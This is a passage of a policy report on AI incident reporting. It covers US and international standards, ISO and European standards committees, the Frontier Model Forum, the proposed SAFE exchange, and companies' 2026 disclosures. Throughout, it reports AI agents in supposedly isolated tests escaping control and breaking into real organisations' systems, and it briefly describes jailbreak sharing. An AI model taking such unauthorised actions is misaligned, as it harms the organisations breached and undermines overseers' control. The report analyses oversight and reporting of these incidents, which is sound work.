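Under voluntary reporting, CAISI would receive only what companies chose to send. Such reports can still uncover hazards, as they do in aviation, and the government could strengthen reporting through its purchasing. One of CAISI's agreements is with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. If agencies put the notification and evidence clauses discussed at the workshop into their contracts, suppliers would have to comply to sell to them. The clauses would not bind developers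 that sell nothing to the government.

California's law offers another way, because the state can accept federal guidance in place of its own reporting rules if the guidance is at least as strict. The October practices are a poor candidate because they call only for compliance with existing law and, beyond that, voluntary reports.

CAISI's exposure to political pressure is a more serious objection. The Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that use AI. The instruction does not mention incident forms, but misinformation and discrimination are domains in MIT's taxonomy, and environmental harm is a subdomain. If a similar instruction were applied to an incident form, American records would lose those cases while other countries' records kept them.

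On 4 October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force, whose work overlaps with CAISI's. It reports directly to him and his chief of staff and will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names its leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and senior officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of War and the government's personnel office. None comes from the Department of Commerce, CAISI's parent. The trade commission can sue companies and its chairman helps to run AI policy, so a laboratory might hesitate to send the government a candid account of an incident.

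Some evidence suggests that the incident work can survive this. Trump had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", yet 12 days after he announced the Force, three agencies published advice that treats AI agents escaping control as a real danger. NIST's incident-response guides have also lasted through several changes of president since 1991. But those guides mostly concerned attacks on computers, and no administration has disputed that these happen.

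The centre's commercial aims conflict with incident reporting. An official whose job is to promote American AI abroad has little reason to publicise its failures, and a foreign company would have reason to doubt that CAISI treated its reports the same as those of American rivals. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress broke it up in 1974. CAISI's conflict is milder because it regulates nobody. Candour could also help sales, since customers may adopt AI more readily if they believe that somebody records its failures. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST expects the October practices to strengthen public confidence.

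Testing models could also conflict with collecting reports about them. Suppose CAISI tests a model before release and finds nothing alarming, and a month later the developer reports that the model's agents have broken into a bank. The report is evidence about the quality of CAISI's test as well as about the model, so the staff might be tempted to treat the break-in as an oddity. Developers might also hold back details if they thought a frank report would lead to harsher tests. Yet the testers need these reports more than almost anyone, because the reports show which failures the tests missed. One remedy is for a separate office to receive the reports, remove the companies' names and pass the technical facts to the testers, much as NASA does for the aviation regulator.

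Most of these objections apply more strongly to holding the reports than to writing the form. Anyone can inspect a published form, so if it lacked a category for discrimination, critics would notice and other archives could add one. Outsiders cannot check which reports the keeper of a confidential collection ignored. CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory could therefore write a credible technical standard even if another body kept the records.

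Two proposals in Congress in autumn 2026 would assign part of the work by law. Senator Edward Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, introduced in September, would create a separate five-member board, without regulatory power, to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI. A Senate bill mentioned by The Vanguard USA would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

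## What do ISO and other formal standards bodies do?

Formal standards bodies write specifications that countries or member organisations have agreed on. They do not receive incident reports or investigate failures. ISO's AI committee is drafting a list of the data that an AI incident report should contain and aims to publish it in October 2027. European committees working on standards for the AI Act have finished only one so far, more than a year late.

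### How ISO makes a standard

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and the British Standards Institution (BSI). ISO develops computing standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), so AI standards carry the name "ISO/IEC". Their joint committee on information technology has a subcommittee for AI, SC 42. SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018 under an American chair, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 SC 42 Business Plan* (2024). By December 2020, ISO listed 31 participating countries and 16 observers for SC 42.

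Each country has one vote, as slides by Diab, the first chair, point out. A company that wants influence has to go through a national body, which brings together local firms, universities, public agencies and consumer groups, decides the country's position and nominates experts. A project then goes through six stages, which ISO numbers in tens:

1. **Proposal (10).** The participating countries vote on whether to start, and at least four or five of them must promise experts.
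2. **Working draft (20).** A small group of experts writes the text.
3. **Committee draft (30).** National bodies comment, and the group revises until no country sustains a serious objection.
4. **Draft International Standard (40).** National bodies have 12 weeks to vote. The draft passes if two thirds of the participating countries that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
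5. **Final draft (50).** National bodies vote yes or no within eight weeks, under the same thresholds. The committee can skip this stage if it has made no technical changes.
6. **Publication (60).** The committee reviews the standard at least every five years.

ISO estimates that a standard takes about three years to develop. SC 42's logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, is close to that pace. Genorma's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* dates its registration to March 2024. The public enquiry on the European version opened in November 2025, and the text had reached the final draft by September 2026.

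### What the existing standards require

ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard published in 2023, sets requirements for the policies, responsibilities and checks through which an organisation controls its work on AI. Its controls include a plan for telling users about incidents, a way for outsiders to report harm, a channel for staff to raise concerns, and event logs. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission. Independent firms, not ISO, audit companies and issue certificates.

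A certificate shows that an auditor found these procedures in place, but not that the company has few incidents or counts them as other companies do. In the earlier hospital example, the software company and the hospital group could both have been certified and still produced two records that no analyst could match.

ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, offers guidance on managing the risks of AI. Standards writers use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. ISO/IEC 23894 consists of recommendations, so an auditor cannot certify an organisation against it. It recommends that organisations collect information about their products after release and review what is publicly known about similar ones. They could use an incident archive for that review.

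The ISO/IEC 27035 series covers information security incidents. It divides incident management into five phases (planning, detection and reporting, assessment, response, and learning lessons) and includes sample report forms. But it defines an incident in terms of harm to an organisation's own assets or operations, such as a stolen database, so it is a poor fit for cases like a patient who takes a double dose.

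| Standard | Kind | What it could add in the hospital example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management system | A plan for telling the hospital about the faulty update | What counts as an incident; what a report contains |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on risk | A new look at the risk after the first wrong letter | The same |
| ISO/IEC 27035 | Guidance on security incidents | A trained response team and a review afterwards | Harm to people outside the organisation |
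| ISO/IEC 24970 (final draft) | Technical requirements for logs | A record of what the assistant read and wrote | What happened to the patient |
| ISO/IEC 25870 (working draft) | Data elements for reports | The same fields in both organisations' records | Who reports, when and to whom |

Participants in NIST's May workshop worried that evidence of an AI failure might never exist, so the logging standard may be the most useful to investigators. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists incident investigation and root-cause analysis among its main uses.

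### ISO/IEC 25870, the incident standard

In their May 2026 slides, Raunak and Cihon listed ISO/IEC 25870 among "existing resources", but it was an unfinished working draft that nobody could use yet. ISO's project page still showed it at that stage in June. Its editor, Michael Garris of NIST, described the draft to the same workshop. He explained in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* that the OECD presented its reporting framework to SC 42 in spring 2025 and asked the subcommittee to turn it into an international standard.

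The proposal, published by BSI, the British member, as *Artificial intelligence — Common reporting framework for AI incidents*, argued that countries would otherwise write separate frameworks, and that aligning these afterwards would be harder and slower. More than 60 experts had worked on the OECD framework since 2023, in a group co-chaired by NIST, the European Commission and a Slovenian research institute. NIST, the US agency that houses CAISI, therefore already has a leading part in writing the international form.

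The working draft has 36 data elements, seven more than the OECD's framework. They fall under five headings: administrative information, the incident, the AI system, the analysis, and other matters. The incident heading is the largest because it describes the harm. Garris calls the set "minimally sufficient" and wants it to stay compatible with the OECD's. His team has also compared it with other schemes, including US and EU rules on medical devices, a US form for unsafe consumer products, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. Such comparisons could let a company fill in one record and use it to produce several legal reports.

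The draft also defines an AI incident as an "event associated with an AI system that results or can result in harm", with a note that this includes near misses. The OECD classifies near misses as hazards, so the ISO standard would use the OECD's fields but define "incident" more broadly. Analysts would have to separate out the near misses before combining ISO-style records with OECD figures. ISO's definition would also add to the dozen or so in use, although it might replace some if governments adopt it.

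The wide definition costs companies little, because the standard would oblige nobody to report. Garris lists what it will not cover:

- how to design or run a reporting system;
- who should own and operate it;
- which incidents people should report;
- who is responsible for reporting them;
- who should receive the reports.

BSI's proposal presents these omissions as deliberate, since countries can then fit the reporting rules to their own laws.

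### The European committees and the AI Act

CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standards, have national members from 34 countries, including all 27 EU states, the United Kingdom and Türkiye. Those members must adopt each European Standard unchanged as a national standard, as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) explains. ISO lets each country decide whether to adopt its standards.

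In June 2021 CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. In May 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards on high-risk systems. A provider that follows a standard the Commission has accepted is presumed to meet the matching part of the law, so companies have a strong reason to want these standards. Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), written for the European Parliament, records that the committees missed the first deadline of April 2025 and a second in August 2025. By October 2026 they had completed one of the harmonised standards and were still developing the rest.

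That standard, EN 18286, sets out a quality management system for providers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal recognition to 14 October. The standard is similar enough to ISO/IEC 42001 that the draft includes an annex matching the two. However, EN 18286 ties quality to compliance with the AI Act, whereas an organisation using ISO/IEC 42001 largely sets its own objectives.

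The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 has a clause of about one page called "Reporting serious incidents". The clause concerns the provider's internal procedures and does not create a common report format. The Commission's request for standards covers the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and quality management but not Article 73, and the Commission drafted that article's report template itself. As of October 2026, it had not asked for any standards on general-purpose models, for which it relies on the code of practice.

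ETSI, the third recognised European standards body, began in telecommunications. It is a non-profit association based in France, and companies, universities and public bodies join it directly. Its members can issue a technical specification once the committee that wrote it agrees, without a vote of national bodies, so ETSI could publish its AI incident format in March 2026, 19 months before ISO's target date. The errors in its printed schema suggest that a lighter review can miss mistakes. ETSI and ISO both started from the OECD's 29 criteria, and unless they coordinate, there will be two formal versions of the same list with different numbers of fields.

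### Standards against model generations

| Document | Work began | Published | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| US practices for agents that escape control | After the July 2026 break-in | October 2026 | About three months |
| OECD reporting framework | 2023 | February 2025 | About two years |
| ISO/IEC 25870, incident data | Registered July 2025 | Planned for October 2027 | 27 months, if on time |
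| ISO/IEC 24970, logging | Registered March 2024 | Final draft by September 2026 | 30 months so far |
| EN 18286, quality management | Requested May 2023 | July 2026 | 38 months |

The logging standard that SC 42 registered in March 2024 needed 30 months to reach its final draft. Anthropic released its Claude 3 models that month, and Claude 4 followed 14 months later. A standard written at SC 42's speed therefore takes about as long as two model generations, and developers also release updates in between. At that speed, the date for ISO/IEC 25870 also looks optimistic.

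How much this matters depends on what the standard contains. The date of an incident, the version of the system and the number of people hurt will still be worth recording in 2030, whatever models exist then. Lists of causes, technologies and types of agent behaviour go out of date much faster. When countries approved the incident project in 2025, no US agency had yet defined a "control incident", and the Hugging Face break-in happened a year later.

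One advantage of the slow timetable is that the text was still a working draft in mid-2026, so its editors could add, without a new vote, a field for whether anyone had instructed the agent to act. After the enquiry stage, a change like that could send the draft back to the national bodies.

ISO can also keep lists current after publication. For its currency codes, a maintenance agency adds and removes entries without a full revision of the standard. SC 42 could put the incident fields in the standard and have such an agency maintain the lists of answers. Nothing in Garris's slides indicates that SC 42 plans to do this, and somebody would have to pay for the agency.

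The Commission also wants to speed up the European process. In October 2026 it proposed clearer deadlines, and it expects its changes to cut the average time for a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Four years is still a long time for AI, so incident reporting might benefit more from the plan to let companies rely on interim drafts, and on specifications from other organisations, when a need is urgent. The Parliament and the member states have yet to examine the proposal.

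### Who writes the text, and who can read it

Large companies can afford to send staff to years of meetings, and a multinational can seek seats on the national committees of several countries. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) accuses Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei, IBM and Google of pressing for "permissive, light-weight standards" under the AI Act. The Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21. Of these, 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from universities and 9% from civil society, according to a summary titled *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*.

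Outsiders can't easily check that count. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. Seven Commission officials observe JTC 21 without a vote. The Commission can refuse to recognise a finished standard, but it says it has no power over the technical content of the drafting. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

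The figures don't prove that companies weakened any text. Many of the people who understand AI products work for the firms that make them. ANEC, a European consumer body, also contributed to EN 18286 from the start. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* presents the result as a gain for consumers, though CEN and CENELEC are not neutral about their own standard. JTC 21 also has a task group on widening participation.

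Consultants have a less obvious interest. A JTC 21 member writing in Digi.no's *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort* also leads the group that passes on Norway's input on risk and quality management, and openly mentions having clients preparing for the Act. Such a consultant knows what companies find hard to apply, but also earns money when the rules are complicated enough to need explaining.

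The most likely sign of industry pressure on an incident standard would be a short list of harms or many optional fields. The working draft of ISO/IEC 25870 doesn't have a short list of harms, since its definition of an incident includes near misses. Whether its fields are optional will matter more, but it is too early to judge.

Access to the finished text is another obstacle, because most ISO and European standards cost money. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's catalogue, lists even the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80. That price won't matter to a large developer, but it might deter a patients' group or a volunteer archive, and a reporting form works only if the people who see the harm can use it. The OECD and ETSI publish their standards for free. The Commission's October proposal would make standards developed under EU law free to read, but it would cover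 ISO/IEC 25870 only if that became one of them.

### What ISO adds to the OECD's form

The OECD framework is already available for free, and 44 countries have approved it. The main reason to put it through ISO is to get it used more widely. The United States and China are both members of ISO's SC 42 committee, and under World Trade Organization rules, governments are supposed to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A company can also cite an ISO number in a contract and expect a supplier in another country to understand it. That would help the hospital group, which depends on several suppliers for the facts it needs.

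Agreement among many countries also makes a text harder for one government to change. The White House could tell NIST to drop misinformation from a US risk framework, but it would need other countries' votes to remove a category of harm from an ISO standard. But agreement requires compromise, and countries that disagree about whether a rights violation is a harm may settle on vague wording.

None of this creates a body to receive the reports, so a law, a contract or an archive will have to put the standard to use. Europe offers an early chance to do so, since providers of high-risk AI systems will probably not need the Commission's draft template until 2 December 2027, about six weeks after ISO hopes to publish. If the Commission waited for the ISO text, any delay at ISO would leave providers without a final form. The Commission could avoid this by copying the fields in ISO's draft now and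 correcting any differences later.

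## What can the Frontier Model Forum and other industry exchanges do?

Industry exchanges come closer to receiving incident reports than standards bodies, which only write the forms. Member companies use the exchanges to share failures and weaknesses with one another, usually in confidence and without a legal duty. The Frontier Model Forum has run an exchange for the largest AI developers since 2025, and in August 2026 a group of technology companies proposed another, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Either could spread a warning quickly among its members. But the Forum's exchange is closed to the public, and by October the four developers that had disclosed unauthorised actions by their agents had not joined the alliance behind SAFE.

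### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

At its launch in July 2023, the Forum took on the task of setting up secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, its staff then spent about a year with the members' experts and lawyers, deciding what the companies could share and what legal protection they needed. All the members signed in March 2025. The Forum's six current members can share three kinds of information:

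- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that could undermine a frontier model's safety, security or intended function, such as a jailbreak (an input that gets past the model's safeguards).
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or to manipulate it, including who may be behind them and what signs they leave.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

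The agreement also restricts how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety and security, such as improving safeguards, testing models and preparing response plans. If one member described a jailbreak to the others, they could use that information to test and repair their own models, but not to win over the first member's customers.

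Most AI incidents fall outside this scheme. The hospital assistant that wrote the wrong doses would probably not qualify, because the Forum limits sharing to serious risks to national security and public safety. The categories also cover weaknesses and dangers rather than events. A member whose agent broke into another company could share what the break-in revealed about the agent's abilities, but the agreement is voluntary, so the member would not have to share anything.

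The Forum has published little about how members use the agreement. Its *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this helped them make their models safer. The Forum also used the shared material to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve good or harmful purposes. The update doesn't give the number of exchanges or any example that an outsider could check. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute said it was unclear how the agreement was implemented and used, and the later update clarifies this only a little.

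The blog post *Frontier Model Forum* cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese attempts to copy their models. If this second-hand account is accurate, the Forum can work quickly when its members share a commercial interest, but that doesn't show they would share their own failures as quickly.

Membership also limits what these exchanges can cover. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that much of the risk now lies outside the largest developers. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to the next. By early 2026, people were using hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools, many of them for finance and business operations. Most failures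 of those tools would not reach an exchange among six companies.

The Forum intends to open the agreement to other frontier developers on a trial basis and to build separate channels with governments. It takes no part in mandatory reporting, but it plans to make its own practices compatible with reporting systems where appropriate. To do this, it could have members use the OECD's fields for dates, model versions and types of harm, which would let a company turn a confidential warning into an official report without starting again.

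### Do the Forum's warnings hold?

The Forum's warnings about reporting rules come from companies that would have to obey those rules, but the warnings are still worth testing against existing laws.

The Frontier Model Forum objects to deadlines that assume a company has already analysed the cause. Such a deadline would be a serious fault in a law, but current laws mostly avoid it. California asks for a short statement of what happened, and the EU code of practice lets providers send the root cause analysis later. Even a very short deadline can be reasonable on those terms. Dixon and Frase describe older guidelines that give US civilian agencies one hour to notify CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, of a security incident. The guidelines moved root cause analysis to the end of the process so that agencies could give notice sooner.

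The Forum also argues that broad definitions would produce so many reports that officials would miss the important ones. So far the opposite has happened. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the non-profit research organisation GovAI, reports that California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's reporting threshold. A wider rule for frontier developers might not overwhelm officials. The security executive writing in TechRadar estimated that four developers disclosed probably more than 80 unauthorised actions between July and October. Even if each became a separate report, one office would receive about one every working day. The Forum's concern is much stronger for a rule covering every company that uses AI, or every odd output from a model.

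Its warning that sharing could trigger a duty to report is harder to dismiss. A shared warning can affect when the recipient's own deadline starts, although none of the state laws requires a report merely because a company told a rival about a weakness. Suppose one Forum member tells the others that a faulty setting lets agents leave their test environment. Another member checks its logs and finds that its agent left the same way and shut down a clinic's computers, and a patient was hurt as a result. Illinois gives the company 72 hours from when it has facts that support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident occurred, so the warning indirectly started the 72 hours by prompting the company to check its logs.

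That result is good for the patient, but a cautious lawyer might prefer that the company not receive such warnings. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by specifying that a warning about someone else's system does not start the deadline, while evidence in the company's own logs does.

The Forum is also right that a duty to report does not give officials the capacity to act. It sensibly proposes investing in staff and procedures before the reports arrive. Voluntary exchanges need the same investment, since someone has to read what members send.

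### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, about two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. The alliance had roughly two dozen founding members and passed 120 within a week, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). On 4 August it published a draft of the SAFE guidelines for public comment. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and Hugging Face led the drafting.

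SAFE would admit more kinds of organisation than the Forum does, including companies that use AI, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers". According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would agree to report these events:

- an AI system accesses or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation;
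- an AI system breaches confidential information;
- an AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised;
- certain near misses.

Under the draft, intent does not affect whether an event must be reported. A company that believed its agent was attacking a simulated target could offer that as an explanation, but would still have to report the event. The rule suits the July incidents, in which agents in supposedly isolated tests reached real companies.

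SAFE also covers events that the US agencies' October definition of a control incident excludes. For example, if a purchasing agent obeyed a hidden instruction and leaked a price list, the leak would probably be reportable under SAFE. SAFE would still not cover many other harms, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm or an assistant doubling a patient's dose, because neither system has broken into anything.

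The deadlines come in stages:

- **As soon as possible:** the member notifies the affected organisations. Cybersecurity Dive adds a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a "credible" exposure of their data.
- **Within four business days:** the member sends SAFE a confidential first report.
- **Within 30 days:** the member publishes a preliminary factual report, where appropriate and subject to security, legal and investigative constraints.
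- **Within 90 days:** the member provides an update on repairs.

The 30-day publication rule matters most to outsiders, but its qualifications are broad enough that a reluctant company could often avoid publishing. The first two deadlines would still give victims and other members early warning, even if the public never saw a report.

Members would have to preserve the prompts, the records of the agent's steps and tool use, and the agent's permissions. An Nvidia vice-president compared the harness, the software through which a model uses its tools, to an aircraft's flight recorder. SAFE's analysts would look for failures that recur across companies. The exchange could then publish tests, detection rules and sample configurations for others to reuse, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

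Existing systems for reporting software flaws cannot easily do this. A security executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* says that when a model uses access it should never have had, there may be no patch to issue and no vulnerability number to publish. He expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tries to cross a boundary and fails rarely makes the news.

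### Who controls SAFE, and who has joined

The draft proposes independent governance, so that no single vendor or part of the industry controls the findings. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* reports that the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, has since taken the alliance over from Nvidia. This makes the exchange more credible, since Nvidia sells chips to many of the companies whose failures the exchange would analyse. The alliance still promotes the view that open AI systems are necessary for security, so readers would want to see it treat failures of open models as critically as those of closed ones.

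The alliance's origins also suggest a wish to influence regulation. In Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026), Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy said that the alliance grew out of discussions in the White House and Congress about new laws, and that Nvidia wanted to get ahead of them. A working exchange would give companies an argument against a mandatory one.

On 9 October, Tech.eu reported that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were still not members of the alliance. Asked about OpenAI, the Nvidia official said that hundreds of companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them. He did not say whether OpenAI had applied. Microsoft is a member and Amazon has contributed code, so the alliance overlaps with the Forum, but it lacks the developers whose reports it needs most.

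Both OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter in August calling for a collective response to AI-powered cyberattacks. The Korea Times' summary, *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026), mentions model access, funding and better testing, but no commitment to report incidents. Signing such a letter is much easier than telling a rival's engineers about one's own mistakes.

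SAFE is still a proposal. The Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, lists it as a current request for comments, and there is no public sign that it has started receiving reports.

### CISA's playbook

In January 2025, CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, written by its partnership with industry, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily tell the government about attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them, and it includes checklists of what to send. It treats AI incidents as a branch of cybersecurity, so it is poorly suited to cases where an agent breaks its limits without an attacker.

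The playbook relies on a 2015 law that may be relevant to other exchanges. When companies share technical signs of a cyberattack, the law protects them from some lawsuits and exempts the sharing from federal competition law. These protections might cover a description of how an AI agent got into a network, but not an explanation of how its training led it to try. Congress let the law lapse in autumn 2025 and then revived it for only a few months, so a permanent exchange could not safely depend on it.

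### What holds companies back

A company that reports its own failure may be giving evidence to people who want to sue or penalise it. SAFE has no safe harbour to formally protect those who come forward. *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026), a news digest from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 and later asked a court to temporarily halt the development of ChatGPT, citing models that had escaped restraints, including in the Hugging Face incident. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating several AI companies.

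OpenAI had little choice about disclosing the Hugging Face incident, since the victim had already announced it. When the victim hasn't noticed an incident, the company can choose whether to disclose it, and the Florida motion would make its lawyers cautious about doing so. GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours that reward early and candid reports. The protection could be limited, with lawmakers forbidding officials to use a report as grounds for a fine but leaving courts free to examine the original logs and award compensation to victims.

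Competition law also complicates sharing. Rivals who exchange information can break the law if this helps them coordinate prices or output. Describing a jailbreak carries little of this risk, but jointly deciding to delay a product carries much more, even if the reason is safety. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements ensure that it complies with competition law, but it publishes few details, so another exchange could not simply copy them.

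Reputation is probably a simpler obstacle. If only one developer reports its agents' failures, customers may conclude that its agents are the worst. The Nvidia official acknowledged to Tech.eu that some companies would ask whether sharing was in their own interest. Another Nvidia executive told Axios that he had met "very little pushback" against SAFE. That is encouraging, but the companies with the most to disclose were not members.

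Exchanges between companies also don't help people outside those companies. Researchers who find a flaw often don't know where to report it, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Developers run several inboxes with different forms and rules, and reporting a flaw to one doesn't make it faster to report it to another. Some researchers therefore post jailbreaks on social media. The Initiative has built a channel for flaw reports, which could reveal failures that a developer would prefer not to share.

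### What companies disclosed in 2026

The events of 2026 tested voluntary disclosure. The Korea Times reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic discovered that its own models had entered three organisations' systems during tests. Those tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

OpenAI's agents also gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. ASPI places the breach some weeks after 27 May and reports that OpenAI apologised for the access and the late notice. This is evidently the case behind the 84-day delay that TechRadar mentions, so the breach would have happened in June or early July and the notice would have come in September or the first days of October.

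| Company and event | When it happened | When the company knew | When it was disclosed | Who disclosed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | Probably June or early July | Unclear | OpenAI told Australia 84 days after the breach | OpenAI told the government; unclear who told the public |
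| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | After the mid-July break-in at Hugging Face | 30 or 31 July | Anthropic |
| Google: breach by a Gemini model | May | Confirmed about four months later | By October | Unclear |
| Meta: unauthorised actions by agents | Unclear | Unclear | Between July and October | Meta, by TechRadar's account |

In the two cases with the clearest dates, the companies took much longer to discover the incident than to announce it. OpenAI published its account a day after it identified its agents. Anthropic's models had been inside other organisations' systems for up to three months before the company noticed, and it disclosed this within about two weeks. A deadline that starts when the company knows of the incident, as SAFE's and the legal deadlines do, would have brought disclosure forward by only a few days in either case.

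Better records would have helped more. GovAI wants developers to preserve specified data and make it easier to tell whose agent took an action. Hugging Face could then have asked OpenAI about the attack directly, instead of waiting for the company to work it out.

The Medicare case may be different. An apology for late notice suggests that OpenAI could have told Australia sooner, but ASPI does not say when the company learned of the breach. Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether the company delayed because it was investigating or simply failed to speak up, and they usually depend on the company to provide it. Under a voluntary system, nobody can demand the emails that would show when the company knew.

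Public disclosure also prompted other companies to check. Matias and Zhang note that developers soon found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. OpenAI and Anthropic had been part of the Forum's agreement for more than a year, yet Anthropic found its three cases only after the Hugging Face break-in became news. This suggests that a public account of a failure can reach people and create pressure to look in a way that a confidential technical exchange does not. It does not prove that the agreement failed, because the Forum could not have shared incidents its members had not noticed.

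Overall, voluntary disclosure revealed more than the reporting laws did. According to GovAI, the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, victims and government evaluators. OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but the EU does not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. The table includes only disclosed incidents, and nobody knows how many remain hidden. According to ASPI, the Australian government wants to require companies to report such incidents to the affected organisation and to the country's cyber intelligence agency, and hoped to introduce legislation before the end of 2026.

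### Combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting

In 2024, Dixon and Frase of CSET proposed a hybrid system that would use all three kinds of reporting, so that each covers some of the others' gaps. One federal authority would set minimum requirements, which agencies and private organisations could adapt to their fields.

Dixon and Frase suggest a voluntary option may also reduce companies' resistance to the mandatory one. They want the public channel designed with particular attention to the groups that biased systems affect most.

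Cybersecurity offers a precedent for sharing information about AI incidents. A voluntary list of software vulnerabilities opened in 1999, and NIST published a guide to sharing information about threats in 2016. Surveys found that more organisations were using such information, but they struggled to find reliable sources and did not know what they could legally share. US regulators then moved towards requiring reports within fixed deadlines, such as 36 hours for banks and 72 for credit unions. This history suggests that a clear legal duty can make sharing easier by removing doubt about what is allowed, but the Forum fears that mandatory rules will discourage it.

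The cybersecurity example shows that the government changed its approach, but not that the new rules made anyone safer. CISA's rule for critical infrastructure was still not in force in November 2026, more than four years after Congress asked for it. Aviation also lends some support to the Forum's reply, because its confidential reports go to NASA rather than to the regulator that can impose penalties. An office that both received confidential reports and punished companies might lose the voluntary reports that the hybrid system needs.

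Dixon and Frase, like the Forum, accept mandatory reports of serious events and voluntary channels for the rest, so much of the dispute is about which events are serious enough to require a report. The Forum would leave near misses to voluntary sharing, while GovAI would require reports of them and would also cover events during training, evaluation and internal use.

The 2026 incidents support GovAI's position on break-ins during evaluation. Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and the three organisations in Anthropic's case were real outsiders, and a rule that covers only death or injury would miss most such events. The EU code has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which shows that lawmakers can include them without requiring a report of every anomaly. The case for requiring companies to report all near misses is weaker, because nobody knows how many there are and a company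 can easily argue that an event never came close to causing harm.

The Hugging Face attack also supports CSET's inclusion of outsiders, since the victim gave the first public account of it. But somebody would have to match reports from the three channels to combine them. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI had identified its agents, so the announcement and OpenAI's later notice to the EU could look like reports of two different incidents.

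## What can national AI safety institutes do, and who links them?

The UK opened one of the first government-backed AI safety institutes in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2025. Japan, Singapore, Canada and several other countries have their own, and the US has its centre at NIST.

Industry exchanges receive reports only of failures that a company has noticed and decided to share, but an institute can find some failures itself. Its staff often test models before release, or with safety filters switched off, and they can record every step that an agent takes. Ordinary users see none of this, so they could not report it.

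### What the UK institute found in its own tests

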